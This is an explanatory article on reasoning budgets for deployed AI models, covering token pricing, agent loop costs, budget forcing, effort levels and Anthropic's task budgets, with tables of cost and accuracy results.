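# Reasoning Budgets for Deployed AI Systems: Capping, Allocating and Logging Inference-Time Compute

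## Reasoning tokens, what they cost, and where a limit can be set

A reasoning budget is any limit or target for how much computation an AI model may use on a request, a task or a user. Such limits became a practical matter when language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to work through problems at length before answering. The model generates this reasoning as text, piece by piece, just as it generates the answer, and the customer pays for every piece. Researchers call the computation used to run a trained model inference-time compute, as distinct from the computation used to train it.

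A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of one. Models read and write in tokens, and companies charge by the token. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* estimates, as a rule of thumb, that an English token averages about four characters and that 100 tokens make about 75 words. How text is split into tokens depends on the model and on details such as spacing, so "red" with a space in front of it may be a different token from "red" without one. Tokens that go into the model are input, and tokens that come out are output.

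Reasoning tokens are the output a model generates to work through a problem before or between the parts it shows. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls them thinking tokens. To find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, for instance, a Claude model first writes out the steps of Euclid's algorithm and then composes its reply. On harder problems, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, it also tries different approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. A sample usage record in Anthropic's *Steering thinking* lists 348 output tokens, 312 of them thinking tokens, which leaves 36 for the visible reply. *Token Budgets* (2026), a study of 63 incidents in which AI agents overran their budgets, puts hidden reasoning at 5 to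 50 times the volume of the visible text.

Vendors bill reasoning tokens as output, typically the most expensive category on a price list. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the high price to models generating output one token at a time, with a separate step of computation for each. Reasoning tokens need that step just as answer tokens do, even if nobody reads them.

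Usually nobody outside the company reads the raw reasoning. Anthropic never returns it. A different model writes a summary instead, which Anthropic describes as a safeguard against misuse, and on its newest models even the summary is off unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic charges for the full reasoning and nothing for the summary, so the bill is the same either way. Customers therefore pay for text they cannot count and have to rely on the token count in the vendor's usage record. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) found the same practice at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and addresses how to check that count from outside.

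Reasoning models also let users choose how much inference-time compute to use. Developers used to pick a model and accept whatever length of answer came back. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, let them trade speed against depth of thought without switching models, as *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) describes. The usual control today is an effort level, a setting such as low, medium or high that tells a model how thoroughly to reason without fixing a number of tokens. Raising it changes how many tokens the model generates but not the price per token, as OpenAI notes in its price list for large business customers. The range of choice has recently narrowed, since developers using Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 can lower the effort but cannot switch thinking off.

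Neither the list price nor the effort level determines what a request will cost. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, sent 30 problems from a mathematics competition to Claude Sonnet 5 five times each, without changing the effort setting. The median call cost 4 cents and the most expensive cost 53. Moon also cites a comparison of models by Chen and colleagues, in which the model with the lower list price cost more to use in roughly a third of 336 cases.

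### The agent loop

A call is one request to a model and its response. Answering a single question takes one call, but most of the money at stake in reasoning budgets goes to agents, which make many. An agent is a program in which a model acts through tools such as a file editor or a command line. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent works. The program sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the original text and calls the model again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool request.

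Anthropic's documentation for its agent software illustrates the loop with an instruction to fix the failing tests in a file. After the first call to the model, the agent runs the tests and three fail. After the second, it reads two files. After the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it reports success. One run consists of these four calls, the tool use between them and any sub-agents (further agents to which the main one hands part of the work). A larger job can chain dozens of tool calls.

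Each new call contains the whole history so far, including earlier tool results. In Codex, OpenAI's agent, every request is self-contained, and the server keeps nothing between requests. The input therefore grows with every call, and the total input over a run grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If a run starts with 10,500 input tokens and adds 1,000 per call, 40 calls use 1.2 million input tokens in total and 80 calls use 4 million.

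Caching can reduce this cost, because if the beginning of a prompt exactly matches one that the vendor processed a few minutes earlier, the vendor can reuse that work and charge much less for it. To keep the match exact, Bolin's colleagues add new messages at the end of the history and avoid altering old ones.

### Cost and delay of a run

The cost of a run is a sum over its calls:

cost = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

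An example run makes 40 calls, each with 30,000 input tokens on average, 2,000 reasoning tokens and 500 tokens of visible output. The example uses GPT-6 Astra's standard rates of 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens, with reasoning tokens counted as output. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives these rates and prices cached input at a tenth of the input rate.

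| Item | Tokens in the run | Cost without caching | Cost with all input cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1,200,000 | $12.00 | $1.20 |
| Reasoning | 80,000 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Visible output | 20,000 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | 1,300,000 | $17.00 | $6.20 |

Reasoning accounts for less than a quarter of the bill without caching, so a developer who wanted to save money would start with the input. Caching makes reasoning the largest item, at almost two thirds of the bill.

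The last column slightly understates the cost of cached input because it leaves out the charge for writing text to the cache. OpenAI charges 12.50 dollars per million tokens for a stored copy that lasts 30 minutes. If the 40 calls follow the growing pattern above, 49,500 tokens are written to the cache once each and the other 1.15 million are read from it, so input costs about 1.77 dollars, still less than half the cost of reasoning.

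Most measurements of real agents have found the opposite. Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt 500 software repairs, four times each. They broke down the costs for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that cached input was the largest expense in every phase of the work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews several studies with the same result. The results differ because the histories differ in length. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, one reasoning token costs as much as 50 cached ones, so 2,000 reasoning tokens per call cost as much as a cached history of 100,000 tokens. The history in the table's run averages 30,000 tokens, whereas an agent that reads through a large body of code can go far beyond 100,000.

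The older measurements probably understate reasoning's share of a run's cost at today's prices, at least where caching works well. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 8 dollars for input, 40 for output and 0.40 for cached input, so a reasoning token costs as much as 100 cached ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same input and output prices, but its cache reads cost 0.20 dollars according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, so the ratio is 200.

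Anthropic can also bill reasoning again as input, because some Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the history. If all 2,000 reasoning tokens from each call stayed in the history of the example run, the later calls would read another 1.56 million tokens, which would cost 15.60 dollars at the full price or 1.56 dollars from the cache.

The time a call takes is roughly the number of tokens generated divided by the generation speed. At 80 tokens a second, 2,000 reasoning tokens add 25 seconds to each call, and the 500 visible tokens add about 6. Over 40 calls, the reasoning alone takes nearly 17 minutes. This estimate leaves out the time the model takes to read its input and the time tools take to run, and a slow test suite may take longer than the generation. Anthropic offers Claude Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the normal speed for double the price, which would cut the 25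 seconds to as little as 10.

### Capping, allocating and logging

Controlling reasoning compute can mean three different activities. Capping sets a point at which use should stop. Allocating decides how much of the available compute each task gets. Logging records what each task used. All three can apply to a call, a run, or a person or organisation, and the tools differ by level.

| | Call | Run | Person or organisation |
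|---|---|---|---|
| Capping | Maximum number of output tokens | Maximum number of turns or dollars | Monthly spending limit |
| Allocating | Effort level | Less effort for routine sub-agents | Access to the more expensive models |
| Logging | Usage record in the response | Total cost and tokens at the end | Dashboard of use over time |

Software outside the model enforces a hard cap by stopping generation or refusing further calls. The model is told about an advisory budget and should respect it, but nothing enforces it. Claude's task budgets are an example. Effort levels are also advisory, though accounts differ. *Token Budgets* classes OpenAI's effort setting as a cap that the server enforces, but OpenAI describes it as guidance to the model. Anthropic likewise calls its effort parameter soft guidance and points customers who want a strict ceiling to the maximum number of output tokens.

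That maximum counts reasoning and answer together, so a model can reach it while still reasoning. The customer then pays for the input and the reasoning but receives no answer. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start using its reasoning models. Other methods stop only the reasoning and leave room for an answer.

A cap on each call does not limit the total for a run either. With a cap of 16,000 output tokens per call, a value used in Anthropic's code samples, 40 calls could generate 640,000 tokens, which would cost $32 at the prices above, and the cap does not prevent further calls. This is why runs have separate caps. Anthropic's agent software can stop a run after a set number of turns or dollars, and it counts sub-agents' spending towards the dollar limit. But it can count the cost of a response only after the response arrives, so a run can exceed the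 limit by the cost of that response plus whatever the sub-agents spend before they stop.

A stricter program would set money aside before each call and refuse the call if too little remained. Reasoning makes this awkward because its length isn't known beforehand, so the program has to reserve enough for a bad case. On calls with extended reasoning, *Token Budgets* found reservations 12 to 40 times too large. Reservations that large will make the program refuse calls that the remaining money could easily have covered.

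The right cap for a run is also hard to judge. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs at the same task cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in the extreme case one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Success rates rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off, and the expensive runs repeatedly went over the same files. This suggests that capping the most expensive runs would lose few successes. However, none of the runs in the study were interrupted, and a model cut off halfway leaves unfinished work.

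Allocating reasoning tokens is also difficult because token use is hard to predict. Software experts had rated the same tasks by how long a professional would need, and those ratings predicted token use only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.32). Some developers use routing, in which software automatically chooses the model or the amount of reasoning for each request.

Changing the effort level in mid-run can add to the bill. On Claude models, a new effort level normally alters the prompt, so the cached history no longer matches and has to be processed again. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 10 dollars per million input tokens and 50 dollars per million output tokens. At those rates, caching a 30,000-token history again costs 37.5 cents, while 2,000 reasoning tokens cost 10 cents. Lowering the effort for one easy step can therefore cost more than it saves. Anthropic is testing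 a way to change the effort for a single message without invalidating the cache. Trimming the history can also raise the bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns recovering the lost information.

Logging is less intrusive than capping or allocating compute, but the records can be incomplete or wrong. Each response from OpenAI or Anthropic includes counts of input and output tokens, with reasoning tokens listed separately. Anthropic's agent software also reports total tokens and cost at the end of a run. One of its fields covers only the main agent, so a developer who reads only that field will miss the sub-agents' usage. If the session crashes, the final record may show a cost of zero.

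## Cutting off the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, limited the whole response of Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to 256 tokens. The model used all 256 on reasoning, leaving none for an answer, and scored 8.4%. Budget forcing caps only the reasoning. Software counts the reasoning tokens, ends the reasoning when the count reaches the budget, and lets the model answer with whatever it has worked out by then.

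### How the cut works

A reasoning model writes its reasoning between an opening marker and a closing marker. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the software uses these scores to pick the next token. A logits processor is a small program that can change the scores before the pick. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes the usual method. Once the number of reasoning tokens reaches the budget, the processor sets every score except the closing marker's to minus infinity, so the software must pick the closing marker.

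NVIDIA includes such a processor in its software for running models. The pseudocode below follows the description in NVIDIA's *Thinking Budget Control (Thinking-Token Limiter)*.

```
budget = 128
used   = 0
phase  = REASONING        # the prompt has already opened the reasoning

repeat until the response ends or hits the total output limit:

    scores = model(text so far)

    if phase == REASONING:
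        if (used >= budget and the last token ended a line)
           or used >= 1.1 * budget:
            phase = CLOSING

    if phase == CLOSING:
        set every score to minus infinity,
        except that of the next token in END_MARKER

    token = pick(scores)
    append token to the text

    if phase == REASONING:        used = used + 1
    if END_MARKER is complete:    phase = ANSWERING   # no more interference
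```

The extra 10% gives the model a chance to finish its sentence. One of NVIDIA's sample requests sets a budget of 128 reasoning tokens and a limit of 512 on the whole response. The reasoning can then run to about 141 tokens, which leaves at least 370 for the answer.

The model gets no warning before the closing marker appears in its own text, and it normally writes an answer after that marker. Operators can make the break less abrupt by adding a few words. NVIDIA lets them add "Final answer:" after the marker, and vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, lets them put a sentence before it. The example in vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs* is "I have to give the solution based on the reasoning directly now."

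In a preregistered test, *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compared a plain limit of 512 tokens with a version that ended the reasoning at 512 tokens and allowed up to 1,500 more for the answer. In 9 of 12 combinations of model and task, the second version cut off clearly fewer responses and produced clearly more usable answers. The test cannot separate the effect of forcing the reasoning to end from the effect of the extra tokens, because the second version changed both.

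A program outside the server can make the same cut without touching the scores. Sample code from vLLM first requests no more tokens than the reasoning budget allows. If the closing marker has not appeared by then, the code closes the reasoning before requesting the answer. Anyone running an open-weight model can use either method, while customers of a closed model depend on the vendor's controls. The cap may fail to take effect even on an operator's own server. In a post on vLLM's forum, *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, a user described setting a budget to stop a model from falling into long loops while extracting data from scanned pages. The software ignored the budget without an error message. Comparing the logged reasoning token counts with the budget would catch this.

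### The s1 paper and "Wait"

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. OpenAI's o1 had shown that accuracy could rise steadily with more reasoning, but OpenAI had not published its method, so they looked for the simplest way to get the same effect. They fine-tuned an existing 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 questions, each with reasoning and an answer generated by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

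To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the closing marker. To lengthen it, the software replaces the closing marker with "Wait" when the model is about to write it, and the model continues reasoning. In the paper's example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

Repeated use of "Wait" raised the score from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems, on the 30-problem 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word made little detectable difference on such a small test. With two extensions, the model solved 16 problems using "Wait" and 15 each using "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word at all.

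Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple*, tested shortening and lengthening separately and found that nearly all of the rise in s1's curve came from shortening. A low cap makes the model answer too early on problems that need long solutions, and it solves more of them as the cap rises. Lengthening had erratic effects. In repeated runs with four other models, the answer after the first "Wait" was the same as before in 70% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, and sometimes a right answer turned wrong. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model first answered 9.11, switched to the correct 9.8 after one "Wait" and went back to 9.11 after the next.

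Wu therefore regards a cap as holding a model below the accuracy it would reach without one. That is right for models that reliably finish their reasoning, but a cap can raise accuracy for the many small models that do not.

### Asking for a length in the prompt

A simpler method is to tell the model how many tokens it may use. Muennighoff and colleagues also tested this and found that the model stayed within the stated limit in only 40% of their test runs, compared with 100% for budget forcing. The best AIME score with a stated limit was 40%, compared with 57% for budget forcing. Limiting the number of reasoning steps worked no better, because the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before.

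Verma measured the gap between request and use in two Qwen3 models on grade-school word problems, with five repetitions.

| Tokens requested | Used by Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Used by Qwen3-30B-A3B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

The models reasoned longer when the prompt allowed more tokens, but a fourfold increase in the requested limit raised Qwen3-8B's token use by only 70%. At the lowest setting, reasoning went over the limit on 82.5% of the problems. Accuracy hardly changed, because the problems were so easy that the models gained little from a larger allowance. The smaller allowance did not reliably save money.

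Results on programming tasks are similar. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with a request to reason for no more than 8,000 tokens. The request clearly reduced the share of longer responses for only one model, from 36% to 22%. Asking for brevity in general terms had stronger but less predictable effects. One such prompt cut the share of responses in which Qwen3-8B never reached an answer from 21.4% to 3.6%, with accuracy about the same. The same kind of prompt lowered the accuracy of the larger Qwen3-32B by 17 to 19 percentage points, although that model had rarely failed to finish.

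Training a model to stay within a token limit does not always work. Muennighoff and colleagues report that their model could not count tokens reliably even after being trained to do so. Whether other models can do better matters for advisory budgets such as Claude's task budgets.

### How accuracy changes with the budget

Forcing a cut lets researchers run the same problems at several budgets and plot the results. *ThinkBit* (2026) did this for Qwen3-1.7B on 500 competition mathematics problems. Accuracy was 74.2% with 1,000 reasoning tokens, 77.0% with 2,000, 82.4% with 4,000, 86.0% with 8,000 and 90.0% with 16,000. Without a forced answer and with a limit of 32,000 tokens, it was 90.2%. The returns shrink quickly, since going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens gained 2.8 points, while going from 8,000 to 16,000 gained 4.0 points, or half a point per thousand tokens.

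Twist and colleagues ran a similar sweep on code. They tested seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of tasks, which ranged from short functions to competitive programming and included questions about what a given piece of code does. Each model had one attempt per task and 32,000 output tokens for reasoning and answer together. The researchers first let the models run freely, then forced the reasoning to end at budgets from 0 to 28,000 tokens in steps of 4,000.

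When running freely, several models failed to stop. In more than half of their attempts at the harder tasks, some used all 32,000 tokens without starting an answer. The researchers' detector found a loop in 94% of these failures, meaning a passage repeated at least three times over at least 2,000 characters.

As the cap on reasoning tokens increased, most models' accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off. CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA programming model, scored almost 20 points higher with a moderate cap than with none. The larger Qwen models, which seldom looped, only matched or slightly exceeded their uncapped scores. OpenReason-7B, also from NVIDIA, did best with no reasoning at all. The caps were tested in steps of 4,000 tokens, which is too coarse to detect an optimum of a few hundred.

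Such an optimum can exist. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) tested three small models on 200 tasks. In each task, the model reads a user's request, chooses one of two to four functions and fills in its arguments, as agents do whenever they use a tool. Qi told the models to think step by step within a token limit, stopped them at the limit, and then asked for the function call.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Phi-3-mini |
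|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 40.5% | 29.5% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 36.0% | 74.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 66.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 14.0% | 57.5% |

All three models did best with 32 tokens, about two sentences. With 256 tokens, both Qwen models did worse than with no reasoning, while Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, declined more slowly and still did much better than with none. In a finer sweep, the Qwen models did best with even fewer tokens, 8 to 16.

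The smallest model's errors suggest the cause. Without reasoning, it chose the wrong function in 30.5% of tasks. When it reasoned for a sentence or two, it usually named the right function in that reasoning, and the rate of wrong choices fell to 1.5%. At 256 tokens, the rate was back up to 28.0%, and the model called a function that did not exist in another 18.0% of tasks.

### Why more reasoning can lower accuracy

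Researchers began to write about overthinking in late 2024, after noticing that the new reasoning models spent many tokens on easy questions. According to Wu's summary of this early work, the models often reach the right answer early and then produce more solutions in the same response. Wu's own tests fit this account. The s1 model could still answer correctly with a third of its original reasoning, whereas models that write short solutions began to fail when they lost about 100 tokens.

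Redundant reasoning wastes money but doesn't necessarily make answers worse. It can do so, for example, by using up the output limit, as in the code study, and forcing an answer fixes this. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3.5-4B answer graduate-level science questions within 4,000 tokens, and it hit the limit on 96% of them. Ending the reasoning at that point and asking for an answer raised accuracy by 56.2 points. Some of this gain was luck, since the questions are multiple choice, but guessing among four options would yield only about 25 points.

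A second possibility is that the later text makes the answer worse. The model may talk itself out of a correct answer, as in the 9.11 example, or drift off topic. Qi's results look like drift. The two Qwen models used every token of every budget, while Phi-3-mini stopped early in 68% of cases at 256 tokens and its performance declined less. In one task about the weather, the smallest model chose correctly after 32 tokens, but after 256 it called an invented function named "photosynthesis.process". Qi attributes the decline to worse reasoning, but the models may simply have finished their useful reasoning and then drifted because nothing stopped them from producing more text. None of the three models had been trained to end its reasoning at a natural point, as reasoning models are, so the exact figures probably do not carry over to current reasoning models.

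Long reasoning can also be a symptom of error. Muennighoff and colleagues had their model answer each problem repeatedly until a response was shorter than a set length. Accuracy fell as they raised the limit. They suspect that the model tends to write short responses when it takes the right approach from the start, and long ones when it makes a mistake and backtracks. If so, cutting off the long responses would not correct them.

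Accuracy also depends on how the answer is produced after the cut. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) stopped models after 1,500 tokens and passed the unfinished reasoning to a separate decision model, which picked the answer. This method was right in 75.8% of cases, compared with 71.7% when the original model had to answer, and cost about a third as much as uncapped reasoning.

### Training a model under a fixed budget

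Developers also cap reasoning during training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, software checks the final answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. Long attempts use a lot of compute, so developers usually limit their length, and an attempt that hits the limit without an answer gets no reward.

Zavidnyi and colleagues, most of them at the software company JetBrains, found that this limit persists after training. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a cap of 8,000 tokens and tested it on 60 AIME problems at several output limits. The last row of the table shows a variant trained by forcing the model to answer when an attempt hit the cap.

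| Output limit in the test | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3% | 9.2% | 34.2% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| After training, cap of 8,000 | 22.7% | 50.4% | 56.5% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| After training with forced answers | 0.1% | 7.0% | 31.6% | 66.1% | 77.2% |

The trained model leads by 41 points at the budget used in training but trails by 22 at 64,000 tokens, because it no longer uses the extra tokens. Over three training runs, its responses at the highest limit averaged about 6,200 tokens, compared with 27,300 before training. The researchers call this budget internalization and found it in models from Alibaba, Google and NVIDIA.

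Appending "Wait" to the reasoning did not undo the effect. The researchers took a version trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens, removed the end of its reasoning, and appended "Wait" up to four times. The model used roughly 2,600 more tokens, but its AIME score at the 64,000-token limit did not change. The model seems to have become less able to benefit from long reasoning, in addition to stopping early.

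Forcing answers during training removed nearly all of the loss and all of the gain. A comparison without reinforcement learning suggests that the cut itself was the cause. The researchers trained one copy of the model on its own correct solutions that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, and another on solutions cut off at that length and completed with a forced answer. At the 64,000-token limit, the first copy scored 83.0% and the second 40.4%.

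The trade-off was better on other subjects. The model trained with the 8,000 cap lost only 2.2 points on the science questions and 1.0 point on a programming benchmark at the highest limit, and its average response on the programming tasks shrank from 38,300 tokens to 8,300. A developer who needs cheap answers to ordinary questions might accept that loss. All the models in the study were small, with four to five billion active parameters, and most of the variants had a single training run.

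Comparing models at a single budget can be misleading. The two models in the first two rows swap ranks when the budget rises from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

### One budget for several attempts

The methods above cap a single stretch of reasoning. A program can also split a budget across several attempts at the same question and then choose among the answers. *BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this under a hard limit on total tokens per question, including input tokens.

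Before each call, their program adds up the tokens already used, the length of the new prompt and the maximum length of the output, and makes the call only if the sum fits the budget. Suppose the budget is 4,000 tokens, the program has used 2,900, and the question takes 200. A new attempt may generate up to 1,024 tokens, which would bring the total to 4,124, so the program doesn't make the call. It could still have the model compare two existing answers, because a comparison prompt of 900 tokens and an output of at most four would bring the total to 3,804.

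After each attempt, BOSS returns an answer if one is clearly ahead, tries again if new answers are still turning up, or spends the rest of the budget comparing answers if the attempts keep producing the same few. On four benchmarks with a limit of 4,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.5% accuracy with this method, compared with 58.4% when taking the most common answer from the same attempts. BOSS did best in 22 of the 24 combinations of two models, four benchmarks and three budgets, and simpler parallel sampling did best in the other two.

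The program can never exceed its budget. This guarantee requires only small reservations here because each attempt is short. Long reasoning would bring back the oversized reservations that *Token Budgets* measured.

### Choosing a cap

Verma recommends choosing a cap by experiment. The developer runs a sample of typical tasks at a range of caps and records accuracy, response length and the share of responses that hit the cap. The developer then picks the smallest cap that few responses hit and at which accuracy is within an agreed distance of its plateau, confirms the choice on a second sample, and repeats the experiment whenever the model, the prompt or the type of task changes.

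The table applies a simplified version of this rule to four of the curves above and in Verma's book. For each curve, it shows the smallest tested cap whose score was within five points of the best.

| Task | Model | What the cap limits | Smallest adequate cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a function and its arguments | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reasoning | 32 |
| Grade-school word problems | Qwen3-8B, without a reasoning section | All output | 512 |
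| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Reasoning | 8,000 |
| AIME | Qwen3.5-4B before training | All output | 64,000 |

The largest cap is 2,000 times the smallest. Some of this spread comes from differences between the models in each row, but Twist and colleagues found the same tendency within single models. Several of their models kept improving at large budgets on competitive programming, while the Qwen models got most of the benefit within a few thousand tokens on questions about short pieces of code. The AIME test went no higher than 64,000 tokens, so the true plateau may come at a larger budget. For long agent tasks, the UK AI Security Institute has tested budgets in the millions of tokens.

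The agreed distance depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Twist and colleagues divided all the tokens a model generated by the number of tasks it solved. For Llama-R1-8B, a model prone to loops, the best cap reduced this figure from about 300,000 tokens per correct answer to 61,000. Qwen3-8B used the fewest tokens per correct answer with no reasoning, 8,100 against 32,000. But it solved fewer of the hard tasks that way, and the calculation counts the tokens used on a wrong program but not the harm the program does. They also picked each best cap after seeing the results, so a developer who has to choose in advance should expect to save fewer tokens.

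Setting the cap too high does less harm than setting it too low when a model usually stops by itself. In Verma's test on the word problems, raising the output limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average response length from 290 to 293 tokens. A high cap then serves mainly to stop loops, but it does so imprecisely because long reasoning is often legitimate. In the code study, 99% of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer contained no loop.

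Ideally each task would get its own cap. Qi calculated that choosing the best of the six budgets for each task would give the smallest model 83.5% accuracy with an average of 28 reasoning tokens, against 64.0% for a fixed 32. Qi then tried to approach this by measuring, before the model began to reason, how uncertain it was about which function to choose, and using that to give it either 32 tokens or none. No uncertainty threshold did better than giving every task 32 tokens.

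## Claude's task budgets, and whether an agent can pace itself

A cap on one stretch of reasoning does little to limit the total tokens used by an agent that makes 40 calls, each with its own reasoning. Anthropic's task budget covers the whole job. The developer sets the number of tokens, and Claude sees a running countdown and divides the tokens among the steps as it sees fit. The budget doesn't stop Claude when the countdown reaches zero, so it works only if the model can judge how much work remains and adjust in time. Researchers have begun to measure how well models do this.

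### From a number of tokens to a level of effort

Anthropic's earlier control was a parameter called budget_tokens, which developers used to set how many thinking tokens Claude could use on each call before answering. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older models still work this way, according to *Adaptive thinking*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which resells access to Claude.

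Wong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Confucius Code Agent*, ran Claude Sonnet 4 on part of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults for agents to repair. It fixed 67.3% of the faults tested with a budget of 8,000 thinking tokens, 68.4% with 16,000 and 68.7% with 32,000, so quadrupling the budget gained only 1.4 points. The researchers could not plot success against the actual length of the reasoning, because the budget setting does not control that length precisely and Claude returned only a summary of its thinking.

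Anthropic then moved to adaptive thinking, in which Claude decides for each request whether to think and for how long, and can also think between tool calls. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking* explains the change by saying that this does better than a fixed budget on many workloads, especially long agent runs and those that mix easy and hard requests. A fixed budget suits such work badly because opening a file needs almost no reasoning, while working out why a test fails may need a great deal.

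Anthropic kept the fixed budget on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 for customers who needed predictable delays or precise control of thinking costs, but deprecated it at the same time. Those customers lost the option with Claude Opus 4.7, which AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to 16 April 2026. That model and its successors reject any request that contains budget_tokens. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* reproduces the error message, which directs developers to adaptive thinking and the effort setting.

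The switch can also raise a customer's bill without any change to their code. Sonnet 4.6 thought only if the developer turned thinking on, whereas Sonnet 5 thinks unless the developer turns it off. AWS warns that customers who move a program from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 will start paying for thinking tokens. Setting the old budget to zero does not help, because Sonnet 5 rejects that request too.

Effort levels now do most of the steering. The table combines the descriptions from AWS and from Anthropic's *Effort*.

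| Level | How much Claude thinks | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| low | Skips thinking on simple tasks | Quick lookups, sub-agents |
| medium | Moderately, and may skip it on very simple requests | Agent work that balances speed, cost and quality |
| high | Almost always | Difficult coding, complex reasoning |
| xhigh | Always, at greater depth | Agent runs of over 30 minutes with millions of tokens |
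| max | Always, with no constraint on depth | The hardest problems |

Most Claude models default to high effort, and Claude Haiku 5.5 defaults to medium. The default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, later caused a dispute.

At lower effort levels, Claude reasons less, writes less, combines operations and makes fewer tool calls. Anthropic says Claude will still think about hard problems at the low setting. For Opus 4.7, the company advises reserving the max setting for exceptional problems, because on most work it adds much cost for little gain in quality, and on some simpler tasks it leads to overthinking.

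Google has also moved from token budgets to levels. Its Gemini 2.5 models take a `thinkingBudget`, which ranges from 128 to 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Google warns that the model may overshoot or undershoot it. With Gemini 3, Google introduced a `thinkingLevel`, which runs from `minimal` to `high` (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). OpenAI's levels run from `none` to `max`, but each model supports only some of them, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't accept `none`. OpenAI also offers `max_output_tokens`, a hard limit on all output. On all three companies' current models, developers can choose how hard the model should think but not exactly how long, whereas anyone running an open-weight model can still force its thinking to stop at a chosen point.

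### How the countdown works

A developer sets a task budget by adding a token total to the request, such as 64,000. Anthropic's servers then insert a marker into the conversation that shows how many tokens remain, and update it as Claude writes and reads tool results. According to Anthropic's *Task budgets*, Claude uses the marker to set priorities and finish gracefully, for instance by summarising its findings before the tokens run out.

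The budget covers thinking, tool requests, tool results and visible text. It applies to one turn, which is everything Claude does in response to one message from the user, however many calls that takes. When the developer's program sends back a tool result, the turn continues, even if the program adds a new instruction to the same message. A message without a tool result starts a new turn with a fresh budget.

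In Anthropic's example, Claude has a budget of 100,000 tokens for a security audit of a code repository. Claude thinks and asks to run a command that lists known weaknesses in the repository's dependencies. The program runs it and returns the output. Claude then searches the code for a risky function, reads the result and writes its report.

| Request | History sent (input) | New tokens counted | Budget left |
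|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 20 | 5,000 (thinking and tool request) | 95,000 |
| 2 | about 7,800 | 6,800 (2,800 of tool output, 4,000 of thinking and tool request) | 88,200 |
| 3 | about 13,000 | 7,200 (1,200 of tool output, 6,000 of report) | 81,000 |

The program sends the user's instruction three times and Claude's first message twice, but the countdown includes each of them only once. The audit uses 19,000 tokens of its budget, which is less than the 20,000-token minimum Anthropic accepts. Requests with a smaller budget fail, so task budgets can't be used to ration short questions.

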